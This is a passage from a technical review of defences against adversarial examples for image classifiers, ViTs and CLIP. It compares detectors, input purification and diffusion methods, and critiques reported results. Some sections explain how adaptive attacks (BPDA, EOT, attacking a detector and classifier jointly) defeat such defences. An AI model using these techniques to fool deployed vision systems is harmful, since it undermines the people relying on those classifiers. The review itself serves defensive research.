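Because of the squares, unusually low scores also count as suspicious. This makes sense for RT because its second factor becomes negative when the average error is below 1, and one dominant error then lowers the score.

### Standard results for the layer-inconsistency method

Yun and colleagues' main tests used two convolutional networks, ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and DenseNet-121 on ImageNet:

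| Dataset and attack | Recovery test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.9993 | 0.9750 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.9689 | 0.9861 |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 0.9999 | 0.9708 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 0.9999 | 0.9960 |
| CIFAR-10, Square | 0.8538 | 0.9747 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 0.9431 | 0.9618 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 0.9999 | 0.9789 |
| ImageNet, CW | 0.9218 | 0.9406 |

Combining the tests usually protects against a weak score from one of them, but it doesn't always beat the better one. Against Square, RLT's AUC was 0.960, well above the recovery test's 0.854 but below the output test's 0.975. Against CW on ImageNet, its AUC of 0.912 was lower than that of either test alone. BEYOND, a detector that compares altered copies of the image in a large separate encoder, scored 0.955 on that attack. But RLT is much smaller. For ResNet-110, it adds 1.49 times the classifier's parameter count, while BEYOND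 adds 11.91 times.

The paper reports conflicting results for RLT against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. One part gives an AUC of 0.9999, but another gives a TPR of only 93.87% at an FPR of 50%. A detector with that TPR misses at least 6% of attacks at every lower FPR, so its AUC can't be above 0.97. Both figures are for ResNet-110 with a budget of 8/255, but they can't describe the same detector on the same images. At the more practical FPR of 5%, RLT caught 88.86% of AutoAttack examples.

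### The later test on a ViT

An earlier version of the paper tested only convolutional networks, and the current version adds a ViT-B/16 trained with ordinary class labels. Recovering every token of every block would take a lot of computation, so Yun and colleagues divide each of the first 11 blocks' outputs into six groups of features and reduce each group to a smaller vector. They also divide the patch embeddings into 14 vertical strips. Each group and each strip has its own recovery network, for a total of 11 × 6 + 14 = 80. Together, these networks have about a third as many parameters as the ViT.

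ViTGuard provides a useful comparison because Sun and colleagues tested it on the same type of model and datasets, with the same budget of 0.03 for FGSM and PGD:

| Dataset and attack | RLT | ViTGuard, attention | ViTGuard, CLS | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.9514 | 1.0000 | 0.9927 | 0.9265 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.9068 | 0.9956 | 0.9844 | 0.8289 |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 0.9999 | 0.9215 | 0.9906 | 0.6790 |
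| CIFAR-100, FGSM | 0.8818 | 0.9999 | 0.9933 | 0.9105 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 0.8454 | 0.9920 | 0.9794 | 0.8128 |
| CIFAR-100, CW | 0.9999 | 0.9694 | 0.9956 | 0.7437 |

RLT does worse than ViTGuard on FGSM and PGD but better on CW. The attack settings differ, so small gaps mean little, but the gap on PGD is more than 0.13, which is substantial. RLT's scores on the ViT are also lower than most of its scores on convolutional networks. Reducing each group of features to a smaller vector may hide some disagreement between layers. The "few large shifts" pattern may also be weaker in ViTs, since Yun and colleagues demonstrated it only on convolutional networks, using 12 combinations of dataset and model.

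All six LID scores in Yun and colleagues' ViT test are identical to those that Sun and colleagues had already published, so they almost certainly come from that paper. Reusing a published baseline is common, but it means that RLT and LID were probably not tested on the same attacked images.

The Protego paper has a more serious version of this problem. For a ViT with 32-pixel patches, the scores it reports for LID on FGSM, PGD and CW match those Sun and colleagues report for Tiny-ImageNet to four decimal places, although Protego was tested on ImageNet. Two separate experiments are very unlikely to match this closely on all three attacks, so Protego's large lead over LID may not come from a fair comparison.

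### When clean images look unusual

A detector that learns only from clean images can also flag harmless images that differ from its training data. Yun and colleagues measured this for RLT with ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. To aim for an FPR of α, they rank the scores of n clean calibration images and set the threshold at position:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

With 1,000 calibration images and a target FPR of 5%, the threshold is the 951st lowest score. This keeps the expected FPR at or below 5% if future clean images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. With 5,000 calibration images, the measured FPR was 5.58%, which is within normal sampling error.

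They then altered the test images in harmless ways without changing the threshold:

| Change to clean images | FPR with the original threshold | FPR after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Random noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

Changes in brightness and contrast made little difference, but RLT flagged more than a third of the noisy images and most of the pixelated ones. Recalibrating on images with the same alteration corrected the FPR in every case. That works if a new camera or file format changes all images in the same way. Recalibration is harder when only some images are noisy, because one threshold has to work for both clean and noisy images.

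ViTGuard may have the same weakness. An MAE trained on clean images would probably replace noisy patches with smoother ones, which would increase the distance between the two versions even without an attack. Sun and colleagues measured false positives only on ordinary images from the datasets they had trained the MAE on.

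## Do models trained on images and text give better warning signals?

Most of the detectors so far have monitored a classifier with a fixed list of labels. CLIP, which has no such list, combines an image encoder, often a ViT, with a text encoder. The two are trained together on captioned images to give matching pairs similar vectors. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, describe CLIP's classification as retrieval because it selects the text that best matches the image.

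The user writes one sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a ship". The text encoder turns the sentence for class k into a vector gₖ, and the image encoder turns the image into a vector f(x). The probability of class k is then

pₖ(x) = exp(cos(f(x), gₖ) / T) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f(x), gⱼ) / T)

where cos is cosine similarity and T, the temperature, is usually 0.01. Dividing by such a small number magnifies small differences. If "ship" is ahead of "truck" by 0.05, it gets e⁵, or about 148, times as much probability. An attack only has to reverse that small gap.

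CLIP can also score an image against sentences that don't name any of the classes. An attack that changes an image's predicted label from ship to truck may also change its scores for sentences about food or plants, which the attacker had no reason to control.

However, these extra scores all come from the same image vector. Once the vectors have unit length, each score is a fixed weighted sum of the image vector's entries, so text prompts can't add information that the image vector lacks. They may still pick out directions that make an attack easier to recognise.

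### Describing an image by 70 prompts

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, by Arash Vashagh and Roozbeh Razavi-Far, tests this idea with 70 general prompts in seven categories: animal, vehicle, person, food, object, scene and plant. The method converts each image's 70 similarity scores into 43 numbers and trains a small neural network on them to separate clean images from attacked ones, without changing CLIP.

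Thirty of the numbers are category statistics. For each of the seven categories, the detector records the total positive score, the mean, the spread and the highest score. It also records how evenly the totals are distributed across the categories and how far apart the top two are.

Eight more come from a graph that links each prompt to the prompts with the most similar text vectors. If sᵢ is the image's score for prompt i and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between prompts i and j, the roughness of the scores over the graph is

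E = ½ Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)²

This measure is low when related prompts have similar scores. An attack that raised the score for one kind of vehicle but not for its near neighbours would increase it. The detector also measures roughness around individual prompts and checks how much the scores change when it smooths them over the graph.

Two numbers compare the image with clean references. For each of the image's two strongest categories, the detector calculates

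Rₖ = (sₖ − s̄ₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (sₖ − s̄ₖ)

where sₖ contains the scores in category k, and s̄ₖ and Σₖ are their mean and covariance on clean images. A deviation counts for more if clean images rarely vary in that direction.

Two stability numbers come from three slightly altered copies of the image, made with small shifts, mild blur and contrast changes. One is the average cosine similarity between the original and altered image vectors, and the other is the average change in the prompt scores. The last of the 43 numbers is the length of the image vector. As the paper defines it, this vector always has length 1, so the number is useless. The average roughness around a prompt is redundant because it always equals E divided by 35.

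Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The attackers had CLIP's weights and class prompts but ignored the detector. For every attack except CW, the budget was 0.03 on STL-10 and 0.04 on the other two datasets. These are the average AUCs over the three datasets:

| Attack | ViT-B/16, trained on same attack | ViT-B/32, trained on same attack | ConvNeXt, trained on same attack | ViT-B/16, trained on PGD | ViT-B/32, trained on PGD | ConvNeXt, trained on PGD |
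|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.983 | 0.963 | 0.989 | – | – | – |
| CW | 0.991 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 0.942 | 0.920 | 0.972 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.984 | 0.960 | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.937 | 0.952 |
| Flow | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.908 |
| AutoAttack | 0.994 | 0.963 | 0.994 | 0.987 | 0.938 | 0.979 |

ConvNeXt is a modern CNN, and Flow is an attack that warps the image slightly instead of adding noise. Training only on PGD lowered the average AUC on the other four attacks by only 0.03 to 0.04. On Tiny-ImageNet, the attack labeled AutoAttack was a 20-step iterative fallback, which is less demanding than the standard ensemble.

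### How much the prompts contribute

The two stability numbers, one of which doesn't use text, helped most. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B/16 and PGD, the detector caught 74.1% of attacked images at a 5% false positive rate using only the category statistics. Each of the other groups was then added to these statistics separately. The clean references raised the detection rate to 76.5%, the graph raised it to 84.0%, and the stability numbers raised it to 88.3%. With all 43 numbers, the detector caught 92.9%.

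Those numbers also take the most computation, because CLIP has to encode four versions of each image. The full detector takes 29.3 milliseconds per image on an A100 GPU, compared with 12.8 for a version without the altered copies and 5.9 for reading CLIP's confidence in its top class.

On Tiny-ImageNet, that single confidence value was often enough. With ViT-B/16, it had a higher AUC than the full detector on four of the five attacks. With ViT-B/32, it had an AUC of 0.995 against CW, compared with 0.917 for the full detector. The prompts helped much more on STL-10, where confidence alone scored between 0.63 and 0.88 with ViT-B/16 and the full detector scored at least 0.97.

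A fairer test of whether the text matters would give the same small network either 70 random directions in place of the prompts or the whole image vector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report either comparison, so their results show that CLIP's image vector contains a strong signal, but not that language makes that signal detectable.

Two earlier detectors, GAD-VLP and GeoDetect, check whether the image vector lies in an unusual place, without using prompts. They measure the distance to its nearest clean neighbours, the density of clean vectors around it, LID, or the Mahalanobis distance, which has the same form as Rₖ above. The nearest-neighbour version of GeoDetect takes 6.0 milliseconds per image. Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared their detector with these four measures only under attacks that also targeted the detector. The geometric measures averaged between 0.65 and 0.75, at least about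 0.09 below the response profile on each dataset.

### When attacked images change less than clean ones

ViTGuard's reconstruction test assumes that disturbing an image changes the model's internal signals more if the image has been attacked. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, found the opposite in CLIP. They added random noise n to each image and measured how far its vector moved, relative to the vector's length:

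τ(x) = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

With noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 per pixel value, attacked images moved less than clean ones, an effect called "false stability". With stronger noise, the movement of the attacked images increased disproportionately.

In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) traced this reversal on eight datasets with a CLIP ViT-L/14. On average, attacked images moved slightly less than clean ones under weak noise, but much more under stronger noise. The reversal appeared with both uniform and Gaussian noise, and with attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

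Comparing the different kinds of noise by standard deviation roughly locates the crossing point. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a standard deviation of ε/√3, which is about 0.009 for noise of 4/255 and about 0.054 for the 24/255 that works well in Malik and colleagues' detector. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) still reports false stability with Gaussian noise of 0.02. The reversal therefore seems to happen between 0.02 and 0.05, or about 5 to 13 pixel steps, though the exact point probably depends on the model and the attack.

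The type of disturbance matters too. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *TTP* that adding a border around each image changed the vectors of attacked images far more than those of clean ones. In the ReACT-CLIP experiments, even a mild combination of geometric changes, blur, noise and colour changes shifted CLIP's class probabilities more for attacked images than for clean ones.

| Disturbance | Tested by | Which images changed more |
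|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, up to 4/255 | Xing and colleagues | Clean |
| Gaussian noise, 0.02 | Malik and colleagues (ReACT-CLIP) | Sometimes clean |
| Uniform noise, 24/255 | Malik and colleagues (*Beyond False Stability*) | Attacked |
| Strong colour or geometric changes | Malik and colleagues (*Beyond False Stability*) | Attacked |
| Mild geometric change, blur, noise and colour change | Malik and colleagues (ReACT-CLIP) | Attacked (class probabilities) |
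| Added border | Li and colleagues | Attacked |
| Rebuilding half the patches | Sun and colleagues (ViTGuard) | Attacked |

Faint added noise is the exception. It leaves the attacker's pattern almost intact, whereas ViTGuard removes about half of the pattern, and padding or shifting the image changes how the image lines up with the patches. This difference would explain the results in the table, but none of these papers tests its effect separately.

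Malik, Naseer and Khan attribute the reversal to the shape of CLIP's feature space. They argue that an attack pushes the image's vector into a small, isolated region. Weak noise leaves it there, but strong noise moves it a long way back towards the clean images. As evidence, adding uniform noise of 48/255 raised accuracy on attacked images from 0.01% to 60.5%, against an attacker with a budget of 4/255 who didn't anticipate the noise. The gap between clean and attacked images also largely disappeared in two adversarially trained CLIP models.

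### Detecting an attack, then repairing the answer

Several CLIP defences use detection to decide which images to alter before classifying them, so that most clean images pass through unchanged.

Xing and colleagues' test-time counterattack starts with random noise of up to 4/255. If the image's vector moves by at least 20% of its length, the image isn't falsely stable, and the method classifies it with only that noise added. Otherwise, it takes a few PGD steps to find a further change δ that moves the vector as far as possible from where it started:

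maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, with every entry of δ between −4/255 and 4/255

This needs no label. The reasoning is that an attacked image sits in the wrong place, so moving it away from there should help. Moving a clean image can only do harm, so the detection step is important.

Test-time padding, from Li and colleagues, compares CLIP's vector for an image before and after adding a plain border. If the cosine similarity is above 0.8, CLIP classifies the original image. Otherwise, the method treats the image as attacked. It creates 64 altered views, keeps those with the most confident predictions, and adjusts the border's pixels with one gradient step to make these predictions more confident. It then averages the predictions, giving more weight to views whose vectors resemble the padded image's vector and less to those whose vectors resemble the original's.

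ReACT-CLIP turns false stability into a measure of how much repair an image needs. It compares the movement under Gaussian noise of 0.05 with the movement under noise of 0.02:

r(x) = (d_high − d_low) / d_low

Attacked images tend to have a small d_low and a large d_high, which both raise r. The method adds r to a second score, which measures how much the class probabilities change when the image is mildly altered, and repairs the image if the sum is at least 0.7. To repair an image, it averages the vectors of ten noisy copies, using more noise when r is higher, then moves the image's vector past that average to a point equally far on the other side.

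The attackers in the following tests had CLIP's weights but didn't account for the detector or the repair. All the attacks used PGD, with 100 steps for padding and 10 for the others. The results for Backdoor as Probe, a defence that edits one of CLIP's layers, come from the paper of the same name (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

| Defence and model | Test data | Attack budget | Attacked accuracy, undefended | Attacked accuracy, defended | Clean accuracy, undefended → defended |
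|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterattack, ViT-B/32 | 16 datasets | 1/255 | 2.7% | 39.2% | 61.5% → 59.8% |
| Counterattack, ViT-B/32 | 16 datasets | 4/255 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 61.5% → 56.0% |
| Padding, ViT-B/32 | 8 datasets | 4/255 | 0.0% | 39.7% | 57.4% → 57.1% |
| Padding, ViT-L/14 | 8 datasets | 4/255 | 0.0% | 51.6% | 69.1% → 68.9% |
| ReACT-CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 12 datasets | 1/255 | 3.4% | 58.5% | 66.5% → 65.4% |
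| ReACT-CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 12 datasets | 4/255 | 0.1% | 61.0% | 66.5% → 65.4% |
| ReACT-CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 12 datasets | 16/255 | 0.0% | 59.8% | 66.5% → 65.4% |
| Backdoor as Probe, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 1/255 | 0.0% | 39.6% | 63.9% → 60.3% |
| Backdoor as Probe, ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 1/255 | 0.6% | 60.7% | 68.1% → 65.9% |

The ReACT-CLIP results show how much it matters that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. Measured accuracy rose from 58.5% at a perturbation budget of 1/255 to 61.0% at 4/255, because the larger perturbations were easier to detect. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, since every attack allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255. An attacker with the larger budget could have done better by making smaller perturbations.

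### Why false stability makes a poor detector

Published results for the counterattack at 4/255 vary widely. Li and colleagues measured 4.3% accuracy under 100-step PGD with a CLIP ViT-L/14 on eight datasets. Malik, Naseer and Khan measured 69.7% with the same attack and datasets, but their ViT-L/14 was trained on different data.

The detection step probably explains part of this gap. Xing and colleagues' algorithm measures movement with noise of 4/255, but Malik, Naseer and Khan found that 2/255 worked best. Weaker noise moves every image less, so more images fall below the same 20% threshold and receive the counterattack. The counterattack helps with attacked images but harms clean ones, and clean accuracy in their test was 61.7%, compared with 76.1% for undefended CLIP.

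They then replaced the false-stability test with one that uses noise of 24/255 and flags images that move a lot. Accuracy on clean images rose to 73.2%, while accuracy on attacked images barely changed, at 69.6%. Across the same datasets, the new test left 90.3% of clean images unflagged.

Weak attacks remain the hardest to catch. In the ReACT-CLIP experiments, r alone passed only 74.2% of clean images and caught 85.2% of those attacked at 1/255. Adding the second score raised these figures to 95.4% and 93.2%. At 4/255 and above, r caught more than 99.7% of attacks with or without the second score.

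### Repair is harder than detection

Using a black border, test-time padding correctly classified 98.5% of images as clean or attacked on ViT-B/32, but it recovered the right label for only 39.7% of attacked images. Perfect repair would have raised that 39.7% to about 57%, because undefended CLIP labelled 57.4% of the clean images correctly.

Most of that recovery came from averaging many altered views. A simple average over such views, without padding or detection, had 34.3% accuracy on attacked images and 50.1% on clean images. The padding method's clean accuracy was seven points higher. Accurate detection helped here mainly by preventing unnecessary repairs to clean images.

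Fu and Zhang describe another defence, COLA, which repairs the attacked image's vector by mapping it into the space spanned by the class descriptions. This discards any part of the attack outside that space. Against PGD at 1/255 on ViT-B/32, COLA averaged 46.2% accuracy under attack across nine datasets, compared with 38.7% for the counterattack. Both beat the adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models in the same table, but only the fine-tuned models were tested against an attack on the defence itself.

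### Backdoor as Probe

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give a particular response to a particular trigger. Wang and colleagues plant one whose trigger is the typical effect of an attack.

They start with 1,000 ImageNet images and PGD versions of them made at 1/255. At the sixth layer, they calculate the average shift in the CLS token's activations caused by the attack. They keep only the part of the shift that lies in directions where clean images have little activity, and give more weight to the quietest directions. The result is the trigger direction, t. For the response, they convert the text "a white teapot" into a direction y in the layer's output, again keeping only the part where clean images have little activity. They then edit one weight matrix, W:

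W′ = W + y tᵀ / ‖t‖²

This is the smallest change to W that adds exactly y to the output when the input is t. For any activation h, the defence measures the output along y:

p = ŷᵀW′h = ŷᵀWh + (‖y‖ / ‖t‖) · t̂ᵀh

Here ŷ and t̂ are y and t scaled to length 1. Wang and colleagues set the lengths of y and t to 40 and 5, so the edit adds eight times the activation's component along t. An image is suspicious if p is at least 1.93, a threshold that 5% of clean calibration images exceed.

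The second term shows that the probe is essentially a linear detector. A defender could calculate t̂ᵀh without editing the model. The probe therefore resembles Protego's linear layer, except that its weights come from a formula instead of gradient descent. The text has almost no effect on the result. Average attacked accuracy over 16 datasets stayed at 52.3% when "a red sports car" or "a wooden chair" replaced the teapot.

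Much of the repair method comes from the counterattack. It takes two steps away from the image's current vector, then one step towards the activations typical of clean images. Average accuracy on attacked images was 52.3% with the first two steps and 22.3% without them.

On photographs of aircraft, the defended ViT-B/16 was more accurate on attacked images (22.4%) than on clean ones (20.7%). A likely reason is that the attacker used the correct label to build the perturbation, so undoing the perturbation reveals information about that label. An attacker who expected the repair would have no reason to leave that information in the perturbation.

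The 60.7% on ImageNet is among the defence's better results. It comes from the largest of the three main models, against an attack that could change each pixel value by at most one step. The defence reached 43.6% on ViT-B/32 and 39.6% on ViT-B/16, the default model. When Wang and colleagues changed the attack on ViT-B/16 to also keep the probe's response low, accuracy fell to 27.2%, even though the attack still did not account for the repair.

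Stronger ordinary attacks also lowered accuracy more. At 4/255, average accuracy on the six general object datasets was 57.2% under PGD and 35.3% under a targeted attack from AutoAttack. On the two scene datasets, the averages were 22.4% and 8.2%, respectively.

Backdoor as Probe is fast when few images are under attack. A clean image takes 3.75 milliseconds, compared with 3.37 for CLIP alone, while an image that needs repair takes 57.4. R-TPT, a defence that adjusts CLIP's text prompts for every image, takes about 176 milliseconds per image. On ViT-L/14, however, R-TPT had higher accuracy under attack across the 16 datasets, 60.4% compared with 54.9%.

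### Using CLIP to protect other classifiers

In all these defences, CLIP is the model under attack. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses CLIP to check images meant for a different classifier. Its detector, A4D, needs no access to that classifier.

Its ten prompts describe signs of tampering instead of objects, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". Krakover and colleagues calculate the ten similarity scores for 200 clean images and standardise them. Principal component analysis then finds v, the combination of scores that varies most among these images. The suspicion score of a new image with standardised scores u is

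s = uᵀv

The method trains on no attacked images, but attacks did influence its design. Krakover and colleagues chose the prompts by hand, by how well they worked on a validation set, and used attacked images to compare ways of combining the scores. The wording of the prompts matters a great deal. "A noisy image", for example, was almost useless.

They attacked several classifiers on Tiny-ImageNet, using a budget of 8/255 for the attacks that have one. The attacks targeted the classifier and ignored CLIP. The last column gives a simple baseline that estimates the amount of noise in the image with wavelets:

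| Attack | A4D, DeiT-Small | A4D, ConvNeXt-Tiny | A4D, Wide ResNet | Wavelet baseline, DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.996 | 0.960 |
| PGD | 0.982 | 0.954 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| AutoAttack | 0.984 | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.937 |
| BIM | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.994 | 0.904 |
| Square | 0.978 | 0.982 | 0.936 | 0.569 |
| CW | 0.773 | 0.628 | 0.780 | 0.509 |
| DeepFool | 0.786 | 0.635 | 0.776 | 0.506 |

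DeepFool, like CW, searches for very small perturbations. Krakover and colleagues found that perturbations from these two attacks follow the image's existing edges, while those from the other attacks look more like random noise. A4D seems to be good mainly at detecting noise, and the wavelet baseline does nearly as well on FGSM and PGD. The response-profile detector did not share this weakness on CW, but in that test the attack had to move CLIP's own image vector far enough to change CLIP's answer. An attack on another classifier may barely move that vector.

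Text seemed to help A4D. An image-only version, which measured how close an image's vector was to the region where strongly attacked images gather, scored 0.892 on PGD and 0.663 on CW. Because the detector is separate from the classifier, an attacker would also have to keep CLIP's ten scores normal while fooling the classifier. Krakover and colleagues didn't test such an attack, but CLIP's weights are public, so an attacker could calculate the gradients for both models at once.

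## How well does altering the input before classification work?

A defender can alter an image and classify only the altered version, which works if the alteration removes the attack but keeps the object recognisable. Alternatively, the defender can classify both the original and the altered image and reject the input if the two answers differ too much. Comparing answers is less demanding because the alteration only has to change the answer more for an attacked image than for a clean one. ViTGuard and test-time padding also compare two versions of the image, but they use internal signals instead of final answers.

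### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes two cheap transformations, reducing the number of colour levels and smoothing the image. The detector compares the class probabilities p before and after a squeeze s:

score(x) = ‖p(x) − p(s(x))‖₁

The score is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 2 if the two versions have no class in common. The detector flags the image if the score is above a threshold.

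To reduce an image to i bits, the method multiplies each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 2ⁱ − 1 and rounds to the nearest whole number. With three bits there are eight levels, 36.4 pixel steps apart on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Suppose an attack adds 8 steps to each of two pixels:

| Original value | Attacked value | Original, 3 bits | Attacked, 3 bits | Remaining change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
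| 112 | 120 | 109.3 | 109.3 | 0 |
| 125 | 133 | 109.3 | 145.7 | 36.4 |

Rounding erases the first change because both values are closest to the same level. The second pixel crosses the boundary between two levels, so its change becomes more than four times as large. If pixel values are spread evenly, about 22% of them (8/36.4) cross a boundary, and the average change across the image is still 8 steps.

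Rounding therefore works best when most pixels are far from a boundary, as in a black-and-white image of a digit. If an attack raises a black pixel from 0 to 8, rounding returns it to 0. In a photograph with many intermediate values, rounding breaks up the attacker's pattern but doesn't shrink it on average. According to the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a badly designed squeezer can enlarge the perturbation.

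Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. This removes isolated extreme pixels and keeps most edges sharp, so it works well against attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount. It also works well against CW attacks. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) attributes this to CW's minimal changes, which are easy to undo.

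*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reported that the combined detector was 99.74% accurate on a small set of attacks from static attackers. The paper then built adversarial examples that received the same wrong label with and without squeezing, which kept the score below the threshold. On ViTs, feature squeezing was unreliable even against static attackers, with AUCs as low as 0.55 in Sun and colleagues' tests.

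### Compression and denoising on transformers

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, provided early evidence on how transformers respond to these defences. They attacked ten models on 1,000 ImageNet images that all ten had classified correctly, then applied one of five transformations:

- **Median smoothing** over a 3 × 3 window.
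- **Non-local means**, which averages each small patch with similar patches nearby.
- **Total variation minimisation**, which finds a similar image with less variation between neighbouring pixels.
- **JPEG compression** at quality 65.
- **Cropping** two pixels from each side and rescaling.

The table gives accuracy under PGD at 4/255, converted from the paper's error rates. The static attack does not account for the transformation, while the adaptive attack searches for a perturbation that still works after it.

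| Transformation | ViT-B/16, static | ViT-B/16, adaptive | T2T-ViT-24, static | T2T-ViT-24, adaptive | ResNet-50, static | ResNet-50, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | – | 0.4% | – | 1.3% | – |
| Median smoothing | 2.8% | 2.1% | 47.7% | 5.4% | 38.6% | 4.3% |
| Non-local means | 64.1% | 13.6% | 81.9% | 34.0% | 73.1% | 18.7% |
| Total variation | 41.5% | 5.6% | 78.8% | 17.9% | 73.7% | 11.0% |
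| JPEG | 9.8% | 5.2% | 76.1% | 29.9% | 72.1% | 14.6% |
| Crop and rescale | 3.6% | 4.4% | 32.6% | 36.2% | 13.2% | 20.6% |

JPEG restored most of ResNet-50's accuracy against the static attack but did little for ViT-B/16. Both JPEG and median smoothing mainly remove fine detail, which matters less in attacks on plain ViTs. T2T-ViT-24, which merges neighbouring patches, responded more like ResNet-50. Non-local means was the most useful transformation for ViT-B/16, perhaps because it can also smooth coarser patterns.

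The adaptive attack removed most of these gains, even though it was fairly weak. Aldahdooh and colleagues used the same perturbation against all five transformations and limited PGD to ten steps. Accuracy with cropping rose slightly under the adaptive attack, a sign that the attack was poorly tuned for that transformation. An attacker who knew which of the five transformations the defender used could probably lower accuracy further. The results also cover only attacked images, so they don't show how much each transformation lowers accuracy on clean ones.

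### How a defence can mislead an attack

An adaptive attacker needs the gradient of the loss through both the transformation and the classifier. Many defences looked strong because they blocked this gradient or made it noisy. For example, when pixel values are rounded, the output stays constant until a pixel crosses a boundary and then jumps. The derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient gives PGD no direction to move in, even if adversarial examples still exist.

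This problem is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* identifies three causes: steps without a useful derivative, randomness, and long chains of computation in which gradients vanish or explode. Seven of the nine defences it examined from a 2018 machine-learning conference relied on gradient masking. New attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially.

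For a step without a useful derivative, an evaluator can run the real transformation g forwards but replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Since most transformations return an image close to the original, the simplest approximation is to pretend that g changed nothing:

∇ₓL(f(g(x))) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z)), calculated at z = g(x)

This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps it is usually good enough to find an adversarial example.

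For a random transformation t, a gradient from one random draw may not help against the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over several draws:

∇ₓE[L(f(t(x)))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(f(tᵢ(x)))

The resulting perturbation has to work across the range of transformations, so the attacker doesn't need to predict the next draw.

Random resizing failed against an attack that accounted for its randomness. The defence enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at random within a 331 × 331 frame, which gives 12,528 possible combinations. In the original evaluation, an attack on a few fixed combinations left 32.8% accuracy on images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. Its designers called an attack over many more combinations computationally impossible. With expectation over transformation (EOT), accuracy fell to 0.0% at a perturbation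 budget of 0.031, even when the attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten tries.

An attack using BPDA and EOT reduced accuracy from over 60% to 0% for the strongest of a set of transformations that included JPEG and total variation minimisation. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites tests that found the same weakness with a newer vision-language model, Qwen3-VL. JPEG cut an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but optimising the attack through JPEG raised the rate to 53.3%.

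Signs of gradient masking include a larger perturbation budget that fails to increase the attack's success and a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass the usual five checks even when its apparent robustness comes from masking.

### Diffusion purification step by step

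Diffusion purification replaces the simple filters with a diffusion model, a generative model that produces images by gradually removing noise. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It processes an image xₐ in four steps:

1. Choose a time t* between 0 and 1, which sets the amount of noise. For ImageNet, the paper uses 0.15.
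2. Scale the image down slightly and add Gaussian noise n:

   x(t*) = √α(t*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t*)) · n, where α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds)

3. Run the diffusion process backwards from t* to 0, in steps of 0.001:

   dx = −½β(t)[x + 2s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw

4. Classify the resulting image.

Here β(t) is the rate at which the forward process adds noise, and dw is fresh random noise. The network's output s(x, t) estimates the direction in which to change the noisy image to make it more likely. At t* = 0.15, the third step runs this network 150 times.

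If β rises from 0.1 to 20 over the full process, as is common, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 66 pixel steps relative to the image, far larger than a perturbation of 4 steps. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never increases the statistical distance (KL divergence) between the clean and attacked image distributions. But noise destroys details that the classifier needs, and the diffusion model must generate replacements.

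*ADBM* (2024) tested a diffusion purifier with different numbers of noise steps. Raising the number from 100 to 150 increased robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 from 42.16% to 49.02%, but lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%.

On ImageNet, DiffPure gave DeiT-S 73.63% clean accuracy and 43.18% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The adversarially trained DeiT-S from Bai and colleagues had 35.50% robust accuracy. DiffPure doesn't require retraining the classifier, but it slows classification. With ResNet-50 on a V100 GPU, classifying one image took 17.14 seconds with DiffPure and 0.062 seconds without it.

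### Why the first DiffPure results were too high

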